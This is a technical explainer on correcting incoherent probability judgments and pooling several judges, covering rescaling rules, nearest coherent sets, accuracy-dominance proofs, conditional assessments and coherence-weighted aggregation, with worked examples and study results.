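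It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a human judge. A bookmaker adds his margin on purpose and knows what his figures total, whereas the power-cut judge doesn't know that his add up to more than one. His total is also further above one, by 15 points against about 6 in the football match above, so the choice of method matters more. For his four answers, division gives a long cut a probability of 0.26, Shin's formula 0.21, the power method 0.18 and Goto and colleagues' rule 0.17.

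There is still some reason to expect the same kind of error in judged probabilities and betting odds. Under the noise account, as with the favourite–longshot bias, small probabilities are too large by a bigger factor than large ones, and division does not correct for that. For a list of unlikely causes beside one likely alternative, the log-odds shift seems the more sensible default. It reduces small answers by a larger proportion, as the methods that beat division do, and it never produces a negative probability. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because Goto and colleagues tested neither it nor plain equal subtraction.

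## Computing the nearest coherent probabilities

The rescaling formulas handle one partition at a time, and they did not use the 0.20 that the power-cut judge gave for a long cut as a whole. Coherentization, the general method, replaces an incoherent set of answers about any related events with a coherent set close to it. The analyst starts from the list of possible worlds that she used to test the answers. No weights on those worlds reproduce every answer, so she looks for the weights whose implied probabilities come closest to them.

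### Solving the power-cut example

The winter has four possible worlds: a first long cut caused by a storm, by equipment failure or by anything else, and no long cut. Call their weights s, e, o and n. The analyst chooses them to minimise

(s − 0.12)² + (e − 0.10)² + (o − 0.08)² + (n − 0.85)² + (s + e + o − 0.20)²

on condition that s + e + o + n = 1 and that no weight is negative. The last square brings in the judge's direct answer. A problem of this kind, with a sum of squares to minimise under linear conditions, is a quadratic programme, and the solver in a spreadsheet will handle it.

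This one is small enough to solve by hand. Let c be the chance of a long cut in the final set. The cheapest way to bring the three causes down from 0.30 to c is to take a third of the difference off each, which costs (0.30 − c)²/3. "No long cut" has to become 1 − c, which costs (c − 0.15)². The total cost is therefore

(c − 0.30)²/3 + (c − 0.20)² + (c − 0.15)²,

and it is smallest at the weighted average of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, with weights of 1/3, 1 and 1. That average is 0.193.

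All three of the judge's figures for a long cut count, but the total of the causes counts only a third as much as each of the others. This is reasonable if every answer has an error of about the same size, since a total of three answers contains three errors. The lower weight also gives some protection against long lists of causes. For the judge who misreads 5% of his memories, when the true chance of a long cut is 0.15 and the analyst lists twelve causes, dividing by the sum gives a long cut a probability of 0.47. The nearest coherent set, with his direct answer included, gives it 0.21.

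If we use the logarithmic distance from the last section instead of squared changes, the problem is the same except that a computer has to search for the weights.

| | Judge's answer | Nearest by squared error | Nearest by logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cut | 0.20 | 0.193 | 0.205 |
| Storm | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Equipment failure | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
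| No long cut | 0.85 | 0.807 | 0.795 |

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, credit the squared-error version to Osherson and Vardi, who called it the coherent approximation principle. Osherson and Vardi meant it for panels of judges, but it works equally well on one person's answers.

### Why the nearest set scores better in every world

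The judge's original answers contain an error, so staying close to them needs a justification. A theorem about accuracy provides one. Whatever happens this winter, the coherent set nearest to those answers by squared error will have a lower Brier score than the answers themselves. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance.

The reason is easiest to see with only two of his answers, 0.20 for a long cut and 0.85 for none. With the first plotted horizontally and the second vertically, every coherent pair lies on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible worlds. The point on the segment nearest to the judge's pair is (0.175, 0.825), and the line joining the two points meets the segment at a right angle. The judge's pair, the nearest point and either world therefore form a right-angled triangle, with its longest side between the judge's pair and the world. The Brier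 penalty is the square of that side's length. By Pythagoras, it exceeds the nearest point's penalty by 0.00125, the square of the distance between the judge's pair and the nearest point.

The proof for any number of unconditional answers has the same structure. Let q be the list of answers, p the nearest coherent list, and v a possible world, written as a list with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. Let |x|² be the sum of the squares of the entries in x.

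1. If v happens, the Brier penalty of the original answers is |v − q|², and that of the nearest set is |v − p|².
2. The list v is itself coherent, because a distribution that puts all its weight on one world agrees with it. A mixture of two coherent lists is also coherent, because we can mix the distributions behind them. So every point p + t(v − p), with t between 0 and 1, is coherent.
3. The squared distance from q to that point is |p − q|² + 2tK + t²|v − p|², where K is the sum, over all the answers, of (p − q) times (v − p).
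4. Since p is the nearest coherent list, this distance is never less than |p − q|². If K were negative, a very small t would make it less, because t² shrinks faster than t. So K is zero or positive.
5. At t = 1 the point is v, so |v − q|² = |p − q|² + 2K + |v − p|². The penalty of the original answers is therefore higher than that of the nearest set by at least |p − q|².

For the five power-cut answers |p − q|² is 0.0057, and the gain here is the same in all four worlds.

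| What happens | Penalty of the judge's answers | Penalty of the nearest set |
|---|---|---|
| No long cut | 0.0933 | 0.0876 |
| First long cut caused by a storm | 2.1533 | 2.1476 |
| First long cut caused by equipment failure | 2.1933 | 2.1876 |
| First long cut caused by anything else | 2.2333 | 2.2276 |

### Other penalties and other distances

De Finetti found this result for squared error. Lindley extended it in 1982 to a broad class of other penalties, but showed only that some transformation of the undominated forecasts is coherent. Predd, Osherson and colleagues removed the transformation in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). They proved the theorem that Hess and Levine restate, which covers every proper scoring rule that changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Under such a rule, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower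 penalty in every possible world. They also proved the converse, that for a coherent set, no other set has a penalty as low or lower in every possible world.

The converse follows quickly from the definition of a proper rule. Someone whose beliefs match the coherent set expects it to have a lower penalty than any alternative, so no alternative can do at least as well in every world. The proof of the theorem uses the distance that each proper rule defines, which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating q when the true chance is p. Under the Brier score this is (p − q)², and under the logarithmic score it is the divergence that Hess and Levine minimise. None of these is an ordinary distance, and most give a different value from q to p than from p to q, but they all obey the inequality in step 5.

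The scoring rule must be proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if he reports 0.6 and 0.47 if he reports 0.65, so he does better by exaggerating. Under that penalty, no coherent pair beats the judge's 0.20 and 0.85 under both outcomes. To do better, a pair of p and 1 − p needs p above 0.175 if there is a long cut and p below 0.175 if there isn't.

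Each guarantee of a better result whatever happens also covers only its own penalty, which the analyst has picked in advance. If a storm causes a long cut, the set nearest by squared error has a total logarithmic penalty of 5.88, higher than the 5.82 for the judge's original five answers. If there is no long cut, the set nearest by logarithmic distance has a Brier penalty of 0.099, higher than the 0.093 for the judge's own answers.

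Hess and Levine compare the logarithmic distance with a third option, which swaps p and q. They show that this reversed version gives the most likely true probabilities if each answer is a frequency observed in independent trials and each term is weighted by the number of trials. For three answers of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99 on a partition, the logarithmic distance gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, the reversed version gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66, and squared error gives 0, 0.305 and 0.695. With a conflict this large, the result depends more on the choice of distance than on most of the judge's answers. The choice matters much less in the power cut example, where the reversed version gives a long cut a probability of 0.212, compared with 0.193 and 0.205 for the other two. All three figures are well inside the judge's spread of 0.15 to 0.30.

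Under the logarithmic distance, if the judge has given an event a probability of exactly 0 or 1, any other value is infinitely far away, so the calculation can never change that answer. It keeps even a careless 0 and adjusts the other answers to fit it.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The gain for the power-cut judge is small. If a storm causes a long cut, coherentization reduces his total penalty of 2.15 by 0.0057, or about a quarter of one per cent.

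The guarantee also applies only to the total, not to each answer. If there is no long cut, the nearest set does better on the causes but worse on "no long cut", which it lowered from 0.85 to 0.807. If a storm causes a long cut, it does worse on the storm, which it lowered from 0.12 to 0.084. An analyst usually cares about one event and asks the other questions only as a check. Minimizing squared error lowers the judge's probability of a long cut from 0.20 to 0.193, which helps only if there is no long cut, while minimizing the logarithmic distance raises it to 0.205, which helps only if there is one. No theorem could guarantee an improvement on a single event, because any change to its probability makes its score worse under one of the two outcomes.

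Many other coherent sets may be closer to the truth than the nearest one. Suppose that the town's equipment is in poor repair and the true chances are 0.15 for a storm, 0.20 for equipment failure, 0.05 for anything else and 0.60 for no long cut. The judge's expected Brier penalty is then 0.114 higher than that of someone who knew these chances. The nearest coherent set reduces this excess to 0.109. If the analyst had kept his figures for the causes and derived the other two answers from them, it would have fallen to 0.032. She could not have learned this from the five answers alone, but she might have by asking the judge what he was thinking of when he gave them.

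*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* gives an example with two events, one of which contains the other. A forecaster gives the narrower event 0.95 and the broader one 0.55. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.75. Both this pair and the one the paper uses, 0.6 and 0.9, have a lower squared-error penalty than the original answers in every world. If both events happen, 0.75 and 0.75 has the lower penalty of the two, 0.125 against 0.17. If only the broader one happens, 0.6 and 0.9 has the lower penalty, 0.37 against 0.625. The theorem rules out the forecaster's original answers but doesn't determine which coherent pair should replace them.

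Coherentization barely reduces an error common to all the answers. The equipment example also shows this, since the judge's three figures for a long cut were all below the true 0.40 and any average of them had to be too. The answers of the neighbour who gave a long cut a probability of 0.02 were already coherent, so coherentization would return them unchanged.

### What people's answers gain

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, the earliest of these studies, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. They then used an optimisation procedure to find the coherent distribution nearest to each student's estimates. No student's original estimates were coherent, and the coherent sets found by the procedure were close to them and reliably more accurate by the quadratic score. De Finetti's theorem predicts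 an improvement on this score, so such an experiment is useful for showing how large the improvement is and whether it also appears on a measure the theorem does not cover.

*Scalable Algorithms* gives both for five other groups. Each judge estimated the chances of 34 events. Ten were basic, such as one stock doing well, and 24 were combinations of two basic events, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". Once the outcomes were known, the researchers calculated each judge's average Brier score, where lower is better, and "slope", the average probability the judge gave to events that happened minus the average for events that did not. A higher slope is better, but no theorem guarantees that coherentization will raise it.

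| Topic and judges | Brier score, original | Brier score, corrected | Slope, original | Slope, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, 47 business students | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Economic indicators, 31 students | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| A basketball game, 29 fans | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.140 | 0.186 |
| Another game, 36 fans | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| House prices and pollution, 17 homeowners | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.210 |

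The Brier scores improved by between 9% and 19%, far more than the power-cut judge can expect. These judges answered many more connected questions, mostly about combinations of events, where people make frequent and large errors. The slopes rose in all five groups, which is the more persuasive finding because it means the corrected answers were better than the originals at separating events that happened from events that did not.

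There are two reasons for caution. Even after the correction, the business students and the homeowners scored worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 0.5 to every question. The table also holds much less independent evidence than 160 judges would suggest, because the judges in each group were forecasting the same few outcomes, and two of the groups were each judging a single basketball game.

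### When there are too many worlds

The stock questions involved 30 basic events, so a quadratic programme with a weight for every world is infeasible. No general method avoids this difficulty, because finding the nearest coherent probabilities is at least as hard as testing for coherence. Osherson and Vardi's own search procedure took several hours on a panel of this size.

People rarely judge events with more than two or three components, so Predd and colleagues' algorithm divides the answers into small overlapping groups, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". It replaces the answers in the first group with the nearest coherent set for that group alone, does the same for each later group using the updated values, and then starts again from the first group. In the power cut example, one group holds "a long cut" and "no long cut", and the other holds "a long cut" and its three causes.

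| Step | Long cut | Three causes, total | No long cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's answers | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.850 |
| Make the cut and no cut agree | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.825 |
| Make the cut and its causes agree | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.825 |
| The cut and no cut again | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.809 |
| The cut and its causes again | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.809 |
| The cut and no cut again | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.807 |

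After five small steps, the figures are within about 0.002 of the exact solution. Each step solves a small version of the full problem, so the five-line proof applies to each one, and the Brier score never gets worse as the algorithm runs. An analyst who stops early therefore has answers at least as good as her original ones.

The algorithm converged within ten passes on all five data sets. It processed the whole panel's 1,598 stock forecasts in about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer. It was almost as accurate as the exact solution. When the researchers corrected each business student's answers separately, the algorithm's average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact solution and 0.276 for the slower search.

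An algorithm that looks only at pairs of events and their conjunctions does not guarantee full coherence. Suppose a judge gives each of three stocks a 0.5 chance of rising and says that no two of them can rise together. The answers about any two stocks are coherent, because one stock could rise exactly when the other does not. The answers about all three are incoherent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't total more than 1, and these total 1.5. The algorithm would leave these answers unchanged. The analyst can add a group that contains all three stocks, but this makes the calculation larger.

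### Treating the answers as measurements

The calculations so far count each answer equally. Lindley and colleagues started instead by asking where the errors come from, and reached a similar calculation. They separate the person who gives the answers from an investigator who interprets them. The investigator may be someone else, or the same person reflecting more carefully with paper and pencil.

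In the internal model, the judge has a coherent set of underlying probabilities, and his answers are noisy measurements of them. The investigator tries to estimate these underlying probabilities. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and the investigator has no strong prior view of the underlying values, her best estimate is the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the judge's answers. Under these assumptions, the quadratic programme computes this estimate.

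If some answers are steadier than others, the investigator multiplies each squared change by a weight inversely proportional to the variance of that answer's error, so steadier answers get larger weights. Lindley and his co-authors estimated the variances by asking the judge for a range around each answer. Suppose the power-cut judge had studied the town's record of long cuts, so that his range around 0.20 is half as wide as the ranges around his other answers. That answer then gets four times the weight, and the estimate for a long cut becomes 0.197. If instead the three causes had the narrow ranges, the estimate would become 0.225.

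The same method applies to the estimates that one of the three authors made of another's death: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural cause. With equal weights, each figure rises by 0.0125 to make up the missing 0.05. But these figures conflict with his estimates on the assumption of a natural death, which were 0.41 for heart failure, 0.31 for cancer and 0.28 for any other disease. The report includes this case but no solution. A least-squares fit to all seven answers gives heart failure 0.350, cancer 0.275, other diseases 0.243 and an unnatural death 0.133, after rounding. Heart failure gains most because both sets of answers raise it: the first four add up to less than one, and the other three give heart failure a larger share of natural deaths.

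The model also estimates how much precision the extra questions add, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Lindley and his co-authors imagine someone who gives a 0.7 chance to a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years. He also gives the crisis a 0.5 chance if effective new ways of using solar energy arrive and 0.8 if they don't, and puts the chance that they arrive at 0.5. These last three answers imply a 0.65 chance of a crisis, and the reconciled figure is 0.67. If the errors are independent and the 0.5 chance of a solar breakthrough is exact, the result is three times as precise as the original answer, where precision means one divided by the variance. If every pair of answers instead has a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when the same thoughts lie behind each of them, the figure is still 0.67 but precision rises by only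 half. An analyst who ignored the correlation would therefore report the right figure but double its actual precision.

The external model estimates what the investigator should believe about the event after hearing the judge, whereas the internal model estimates what the judge really thinks. She therefore needs an opinion about how good a judge he is. Suppose she thought the event as likely as not beforehand. She also knows that his underlying log-odds average +1 before events that happen and −1 before events that don't, with a standard deviation of 1, and that his stated log-odds miss the underlying ones by a standard deviation of 0.5. If he says 0.82, the internal model estimates that he really thinks 0.80, while the external model gives the event a probability of 0.92. The external estimate is higher than his answer because answers as high as 0.82 are much more typical of occasions when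 the event goes on to happen.

In an extreme case, a meteorologist might always give rain a probability of 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one. His forecasts are coherent, and his underlying belief really is 0.6 when he says so, but anyone who knows his record should be certain of rain.

The external model thus corrects for a kind of error that no coherence check can find, but it requires information that the analyst seldom has. Lindley and his co-authors say it remains to be shown whether anyone can supply the required distributions for a serious problem. They also raise the philosophical objection that if people are so fallible that their answers need reconciling, it is odd to assume that the investigator's opinions about those answers are coherent. They reply that the regress has to stop somewhere, and that a person may well be more careful when reviewing his answers than when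 giving them.

The internal model has a more practical weakness, which is that least squares assumes the errors scatter evenly around the underlying values, whereas unpacking pushes them in one direction. On Costello and Watts's account, the power-cut judge's underlying figure was about 0.17, below the 0.193 of the nearest coherent set. The analyst could include such a bias in the model only by knowing its size.

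### Conditional answers

The seven answers about causes of death were harder to fit than the five about the power cut because three of them were conditional. Testing a conditional answer is a linear problem because the judge's number is fixed. When the analyst can also change that number, a rule such as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) contains the product of two unknowns. Logarithms would turn the products into sums, but the rules that require probabilities to add up would then no longer be linear. Lindley and his co-authors call this a fundamental difficulty and handle it by approximation.

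Conditional forecasts also break step 2 of the proof, because the set of coherent forecasts may no longer be convex. For example, a forecaster might give probabilities for rain on the first day, rain on the second day given rain on the first, and rain on both days. Coherence requires the third probability to equal the product of the first two. The forecasts (0.9, 0.1, 0.09) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.09) are both coherent, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0.09), is not, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

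Plain least squares can make forecasts coherent but less accurate. It moves the meteorologist's answers of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.347, 0.776 and 0.269. Suppose that the Brier score counts the conditional forecast only if the first day is wet, since otherwise there is no outcome to compare it with. If the first day is wet and the second dry, his original answers have a penalty of 1.04 and the corrected ones 1.10.

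Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, use a distance that suits conditional answers better. It is the logarithmic divergence with the term for each conditional answer multiplied by the probability of its condition in the corrected set. The calculation searches over weights on the worlds, and the distance has no false minima over those weights. For the meteorologist it gives 0.343, 0.745 and 0.255. The conditional answer moves further than it did under least squares, since it counts only on the 34% of occasions when the first day is wet. Under the logarithmic rule, with the conditional answer again counted only after a wet first day, these answers score 0.019 better than the originals in all three cases: both days wet, only the first wet, and the first dry. So the guarantee holds again when the distance matches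 the way the forecasts will be scored.

When the corrected set gives a condition zero probability, the condition's term vanishes, and the analyst has to run the calculation again for the answers that depend on that condition. Capotorti and his co-authors examined the formal properties of their measure further in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments* (2010).

Conditional answers can also be coherent when they look wrong, which is a reason to leave the check to a computer. Capotorti and colleagues consider an event judged under one condition, under another, and under "one or the other". Suppose a judge gives a power cut a probability of 0.1 on a night with a storm and 0.2 on a night with a hard frost. His answer for a night with a storm or a frost can be anything from 0.07 to 0.27 and still be coherent, because the conditions can overlap. An analyst might expect it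 to lie between 0.1 and 0.2, but would introduce an error by "correcting" an answer of 0.08. For example, if there are 20 nights with a storm and 10 with a frost, including two with both, and the only cuts come on those two nights, then 2 of the 28 nights have a cut, a probability of 0.07.

The nearest coherent answers don't always determine the weights on the worlds. For example, the judge who gave a severe storm 0.50 and a long cut 0.20 left open a wide range for the chance of both. Capotorti and Regoli (2008), in *Coherent correction of inconsistent conditional probability assessments*, therefore aim not only for closeness but also to add no information that the judge did not supply. They look for a solution like the maximum-entropy distribution, which is as spread out as the answers allow. In the storm example, maximum entropy makes the two events independent and gives "both" 0.10. This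 value comes from a convention for filling gaps, so the analyst should not report it as something the judge believes.

Baioletti and Capotorti (2023), in *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, point out that methods built on the general coherence test need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They replace these methods with a mixed integer programme, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and its memory needs grow far more slowly. They tested it on randomly generated incoherent answers, which shows that the method runs but not whether it makes human forecasts more accurate.

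## Combining several judges and weighting them by coherence

The judges on a panel disagree with one another, and each may also contradict himself. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) illustrates this with two influenza experts. Amira gives a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic in 2019 and 0.1 to no pandemic. Benito gives the same outcomes 0.2 and 0.6. Neither expert's probabilities sum to one, and the two disagree about which outcome is more likely.

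To get one coherent pair of numbers, the analyst can make each expert's answers coherent and then average them, or average the raw answers and then make the average coherent. She can also do both steps at once by finding the coherent pair with the smallest average distance from the two experts' answers.

### Correct first or average first

Suppose she gives Amira a weight of 0.4 and Benito 0.6, as Pettigrew does. The combined probability of a pandemic depends on how she corrects the answers and how she averages them. For some pairs of methods, it also depends on which she does first.

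| Correction | Average | Correct first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to every answer | Ordinary | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Divide by the sum | Ordinary | 0.483 | 0.444 |
| Divide by the sum | Geometric | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Add the same amount to every answer | Geometric | 0.458 | 0.496 |
| Shift all log-odds equally | Of the log-odds | 0.475 | 0.475 |

To take the weighted geometric average of the experts' probabilities for an outcome, the analyst raises each probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. She then divides each outcome's product by the sum of the products over all outcomes, so that the final probabilities are coherent and add up to 1.

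With an ordinary average, correcting the answers by adding equal amounts gives the same result before or after averaging. Amira's answers fall short of one by 0.4 and Benito's by 0.2, so the averaged answers fall short by 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. Either way, each averaged answer rises by 0.14. With a geometric average, correcting by division also gives the same result in either order, because it multiplies all of an expert's answers by one number, which cancels in the final division by the sum.

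If the analyst takes an ordinary average and then divides by the sum, each expert's influence grows with the total of that expert's answers. Benito's answers total 0.8 and Amira's 0.6, so Amira's share of the influence drops from 0.4 to a third. In a panel judging a long list of causes, a judge whose answers total 2 would count twice as much as one whose answers total 1, so the analyst would give the most influence to whoever had inflated his answers the most. If she wants to divide by the sum and take an ordinary average, she should correct each judge's answers before averaging.

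Pettigrew proves that two of these pairings are special. Adding equal amounts minimises squared error on a partition. Division minimises a different distance, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for stated answers q and coherent answers p is the sum of

p ln(p/q) − p + q.

Pettigrew considers a family of distances that correspond to proper scoring rules. Squared error is the only one in this family that always gives the same ordinary average whether the analyst corrects the judges' probabilities before averaging, after averaging or at the same time. The generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only one that does this for the geometric average. Unlike the logarithmic distance that leads to the log-odds shift, this divergence has no term for the event not happening. Pettigrew also shows that every distance in the family has its own matching average. For the log-odds shift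 this is the average of the log-odds, although with three or more outcomes the analyst needs a final shift to make the probabilities sum to one.

The result for squared error has an exception when a correction would push an answer below zero, a case his formula does not cover. Suppose one judge gives three exclusive outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The nearest coherent set for the first judge is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so correcting her answers before averaging gives the first outcome 0.425. Averaging first and then correcting gives it 0.467, and no answer reaches zero.

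### Judges who answer more than one partition

Checking coherence requires extra questions, so the events a panel judges seldom form a single partition. Pettigrew's other two experts, Carmen and Donal, also judge whether the pandemic will come in 2019 *or* 2020, and both are coherent.

| | 2019 | 2020 | Neither | 2019 or 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Donal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

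An ordinary average gives "2019 or 2020" a probability of 0.70, whether the analyst averages the two answers to that question or averages the separate years and adds them. With the geometric average, she gets 0.743 if she pools the three exclusive outcomes and adds the two years, but 0.728 if she looks for the coherent set nearest to all four answers. Counting the fourth answer changed the result even though it followed from the others. Pettigrew sees this as a reason to prefer ordinary averages and squared error, and it is a strong one for an analyst whose method relies on redundant questions.

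Ordinary averages do not preserve independence. Suppose two judges think that a severe storm and a transformer failure are unrelated. One gives each event a probability of 0.8, and therefore gives 0.64 to both happening. The other gives each event 0.2, and 0.04 to both happening. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both. Independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the averaged figures imply that the two events tend to occur together.

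This makes sense if the analyst does not know which judge to believe. A storm is then some evidence for the judge who expected trouble, so it also makes a transformer failure more likely. This means she can't average each step of a premise chain separately and then multiply the averages. Here that would give 0.25, while the judges' probabilities that both events happen average 0.34. She should average the joint probabilities and derive the conditional one from them, which is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Published estimates of AI catastrophe that take the median of each premise have a similar problem.

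If the analyst takes the geometric average over the four possible worlds, each gets 0.25 and the events stay independent. With geometric averages, she also gets the same result whether she updates on a piece of news before or after pooling. But a single judge who answers 0 forces the pooled probability to 0, however many others disagree. Pettigrew argues for the ordinary average on grounds of accuracy. If the judges are coherent and the analyst reports anything other than a weighted ordinary average of their probabilities, there is some alternative that every judge expects to score better.

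### A weight from the judge's own answers

These methods work with any weights but do not say where the weights should come from. The analyst could use each judge's past record, but there may be none for rare events. Coherence weighting needs only the current answers. The usual formula for a judge's weight is

w = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance from his answers to the nearest coherent set, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, and β is a number the analyst chooses. A perfectly coherent judge has a weight of 1. The combined probability is the sum of each judge's weight times his corrected probability, divided by the sum of the weights. If β is 0, everyone counts equally, and as β grows, the incoherent judges lose their influence.

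The power-cut judge and his neighbour answered the same five questions. The judge's distance is 0.076, and his corrected probability for a long cut is 0.193. The neighbour's answers were coherent, so his distance is 0, and he gave a long cut a probability of 0.02.

| β | Judge's weight | Neighbour's weight | Combined probability of a long cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.103 |
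| 10 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.020 |

The formula assumes that the more coherent of two judges also knows more. Each step down the table improves the result if long cuts come once in fifty years, but makes it worse if the town has one every other winter.

Collins and colleagues compare this formula with two others from earlier research. One gives each judge the weight 1/rank, so the second most coherent judge gets a half, however much less coherent he is than the first. The other bases a judge's weight on how much more coherent he is than the least coherent member of the panel, who always gets zero. With two judges, all the weight therefore goes to the more coherent one, here again the neighbour. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because it lets the analyst give more coherent judges only slightly more weight.

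### How much correcting, averaging and weighting each add

A group's answer can improve because each judge's estimates become coherent, because the judges' errors cancel in the average, or because better judges get more weight. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) separates these gains most clearly, using a test of 50 British intelligence analysts.

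The analysts read about a region with four tribes that made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. They also learned how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe, and which six of these traits a detained person had. They then judged how likely the detainee was to come from each tribe. Bayes' theorem, with the traits treated as independent within each tribe, gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

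The four judgments should total one, but their total averaged 1.54 among the analysts who worked without a set method and 1.77 among those who used analysis of competing hypotheses. When the same analysts judged only two possibilities, that the detainee was from a friendly tribe or a hostile one, the totals averaged 0.98 and 0.95 respectively.

The researchers measured the average absolute difference between the judgments and the Bayesian answers.

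| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, made coherent | 0.21 |
| The analysts' own answers | 0.23 |
| The analysts' answers, made coherent by squared error | 0.15 |
| The analysts' answers, divided by their sum | 0.13 |
| All 50 analysts made coherent by squared error, then averaged equally | 0.09 |

Making each analyst's answers coherent reduced the error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Weighting the analysts by coherence, with β at 5, did slightly worse than weighting them equally. Averaging three analysts gave most of the benefit of averaging a larger group.

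These are large gains, but the original answers were poor. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe a probability of 0.25 would have had an error of 0.135. The average analyst still did worse than that after the squared-error correction, and barely better after division by the sum. The analysts' poor use of the evidence is probably also why division beat squared error here. When answers total more than one, division shrinks the differences between them, while the squared-error correction subtracts equal amounts and preserves the differences. The analysts' ranking of the tribes contained little information, so shrinking the differences did no harm.

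Averaging many sets of random numbers also pulls them towards 0.25 each, and the researchers found that this reduced error by about as much as averaging the analysts' judgments did. But unlike averages of random numbers, the analysts' averages ranked the four tribes better as the group grew. The final 0.09 is also well below the 0.135 of the person who knew nothing, so the group had some knowledge that was hard to see in any one member.

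Coherence weighting did better in the 2013 experiments on general knowledge. Making the 58 students' answers coherent improved their Brier scores, and weighting the corrected answers by coherence gave a further substantial improvement. Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data using the average absolute error, which makes the effect of weighting easier to isolate.

When a statement is either true or false, every judge errs in the same direction, so the absolute error of a plain average equals the judges' average absolute error. Suppose one student gives a true statement a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their errors are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. Their average answer is 0.7, which also has an error of 0.3. Squared error does fall, from an average of 0.13 to 0.09. Both the weighted and the unweighted averages used corrected answers, so any difference between them came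 from the weights.

Weighting reduced the absolute error by up to 21.4%. This is the best result among many combinations of formula, β and group size, all tried on the same students, so a new panel would probably gain less. The weighted average was better than the unweighted one in all thousand random draws for groups of eleven or more when the related questions were far apart, and for groups of at least 27 when they were consecutive. After about ten judges, each additional one improved the average very little.

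Weighting produced a larger gain in the turtle experiments, up to 38.0% beyond plain averaging. Plain averaging already helped there because the answers could lie on either side of the truth. The task involved conditional probabilities, so Collins and colleagues had to adapt the search for the nearest coherent set to rules that involve multiplying the answers.

The remaining evidence concerns real forecasts, but it is less clear which step improved them. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), by Predd and colleagues, covers sports and economics forecasts and allows for judges who skip some questions. Collins and colleagues credit it with showing that coherence weighting improves group forecasts. Pettigrew, however, says its method corrects and averages at once, with equal weight for every judge. If so, the gain came from correcting and averaging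 rather than from coherence weighting.

Wang and colleagues (2011) had by far the largest sample, with about 16,000 judges and nearly half a million estimates of events in the 2008 US presidential election. The 2018 paper on intelligence analysts lists this study among those where coherence weighting beat equal weighting. We can learn less about other topics from this study than its sample size suggests, because all the judges were forecasting one election, and results in different states tend to move together. If the coherent judges happened to favour the winning side that year, coherence weighting could have done better by luck, and the large number of estimates would not reveal this.

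### Why weighting works, and when it costs accuracy

Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why coherent judges might be more accurate. On some tasks, people get the right answer by applying the rules of probability. Someone who can use Bayes' theorem will get the turtle probabilities right, and the same calculation will make them coherent. On other tasks, coherence is only a sign of knowledge, as with the students who knew that Armstrong was first on the moon.

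Weighting failed with the intelligence analysts, which is puzzling because they also had all the statistics they needed. The researchers suggest that correcting the answers had already captured most of the benefit. Weighting in the earlier studies may also have picked out people who knew the facts, whereas the analysts were judging fictional tribes that nobody could have known about. The difference between the two checks probably matters too. The analysts' check tested only whether four numbers summed to one, which a person can arrange without using the evidence. The check on the turtle answers compared them with the statistics people had been given, so passing it meant getting the answers right.

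Weighting by coherence can make a group less accurate when someone is coherent but confidently wrong. Collins and colleagues found that raising β, which gives coherent judges more weight, usually reduced the average error on general knowledge questions. However, it also made the weighted average less accurate than the unweighted one slightly more often. With a high β, the result depends on a few people who are both coherent and certain. They are usually right, but when one of them is sure that Aldrin was the first person on the moon, the group's estimate is badly wrong too.

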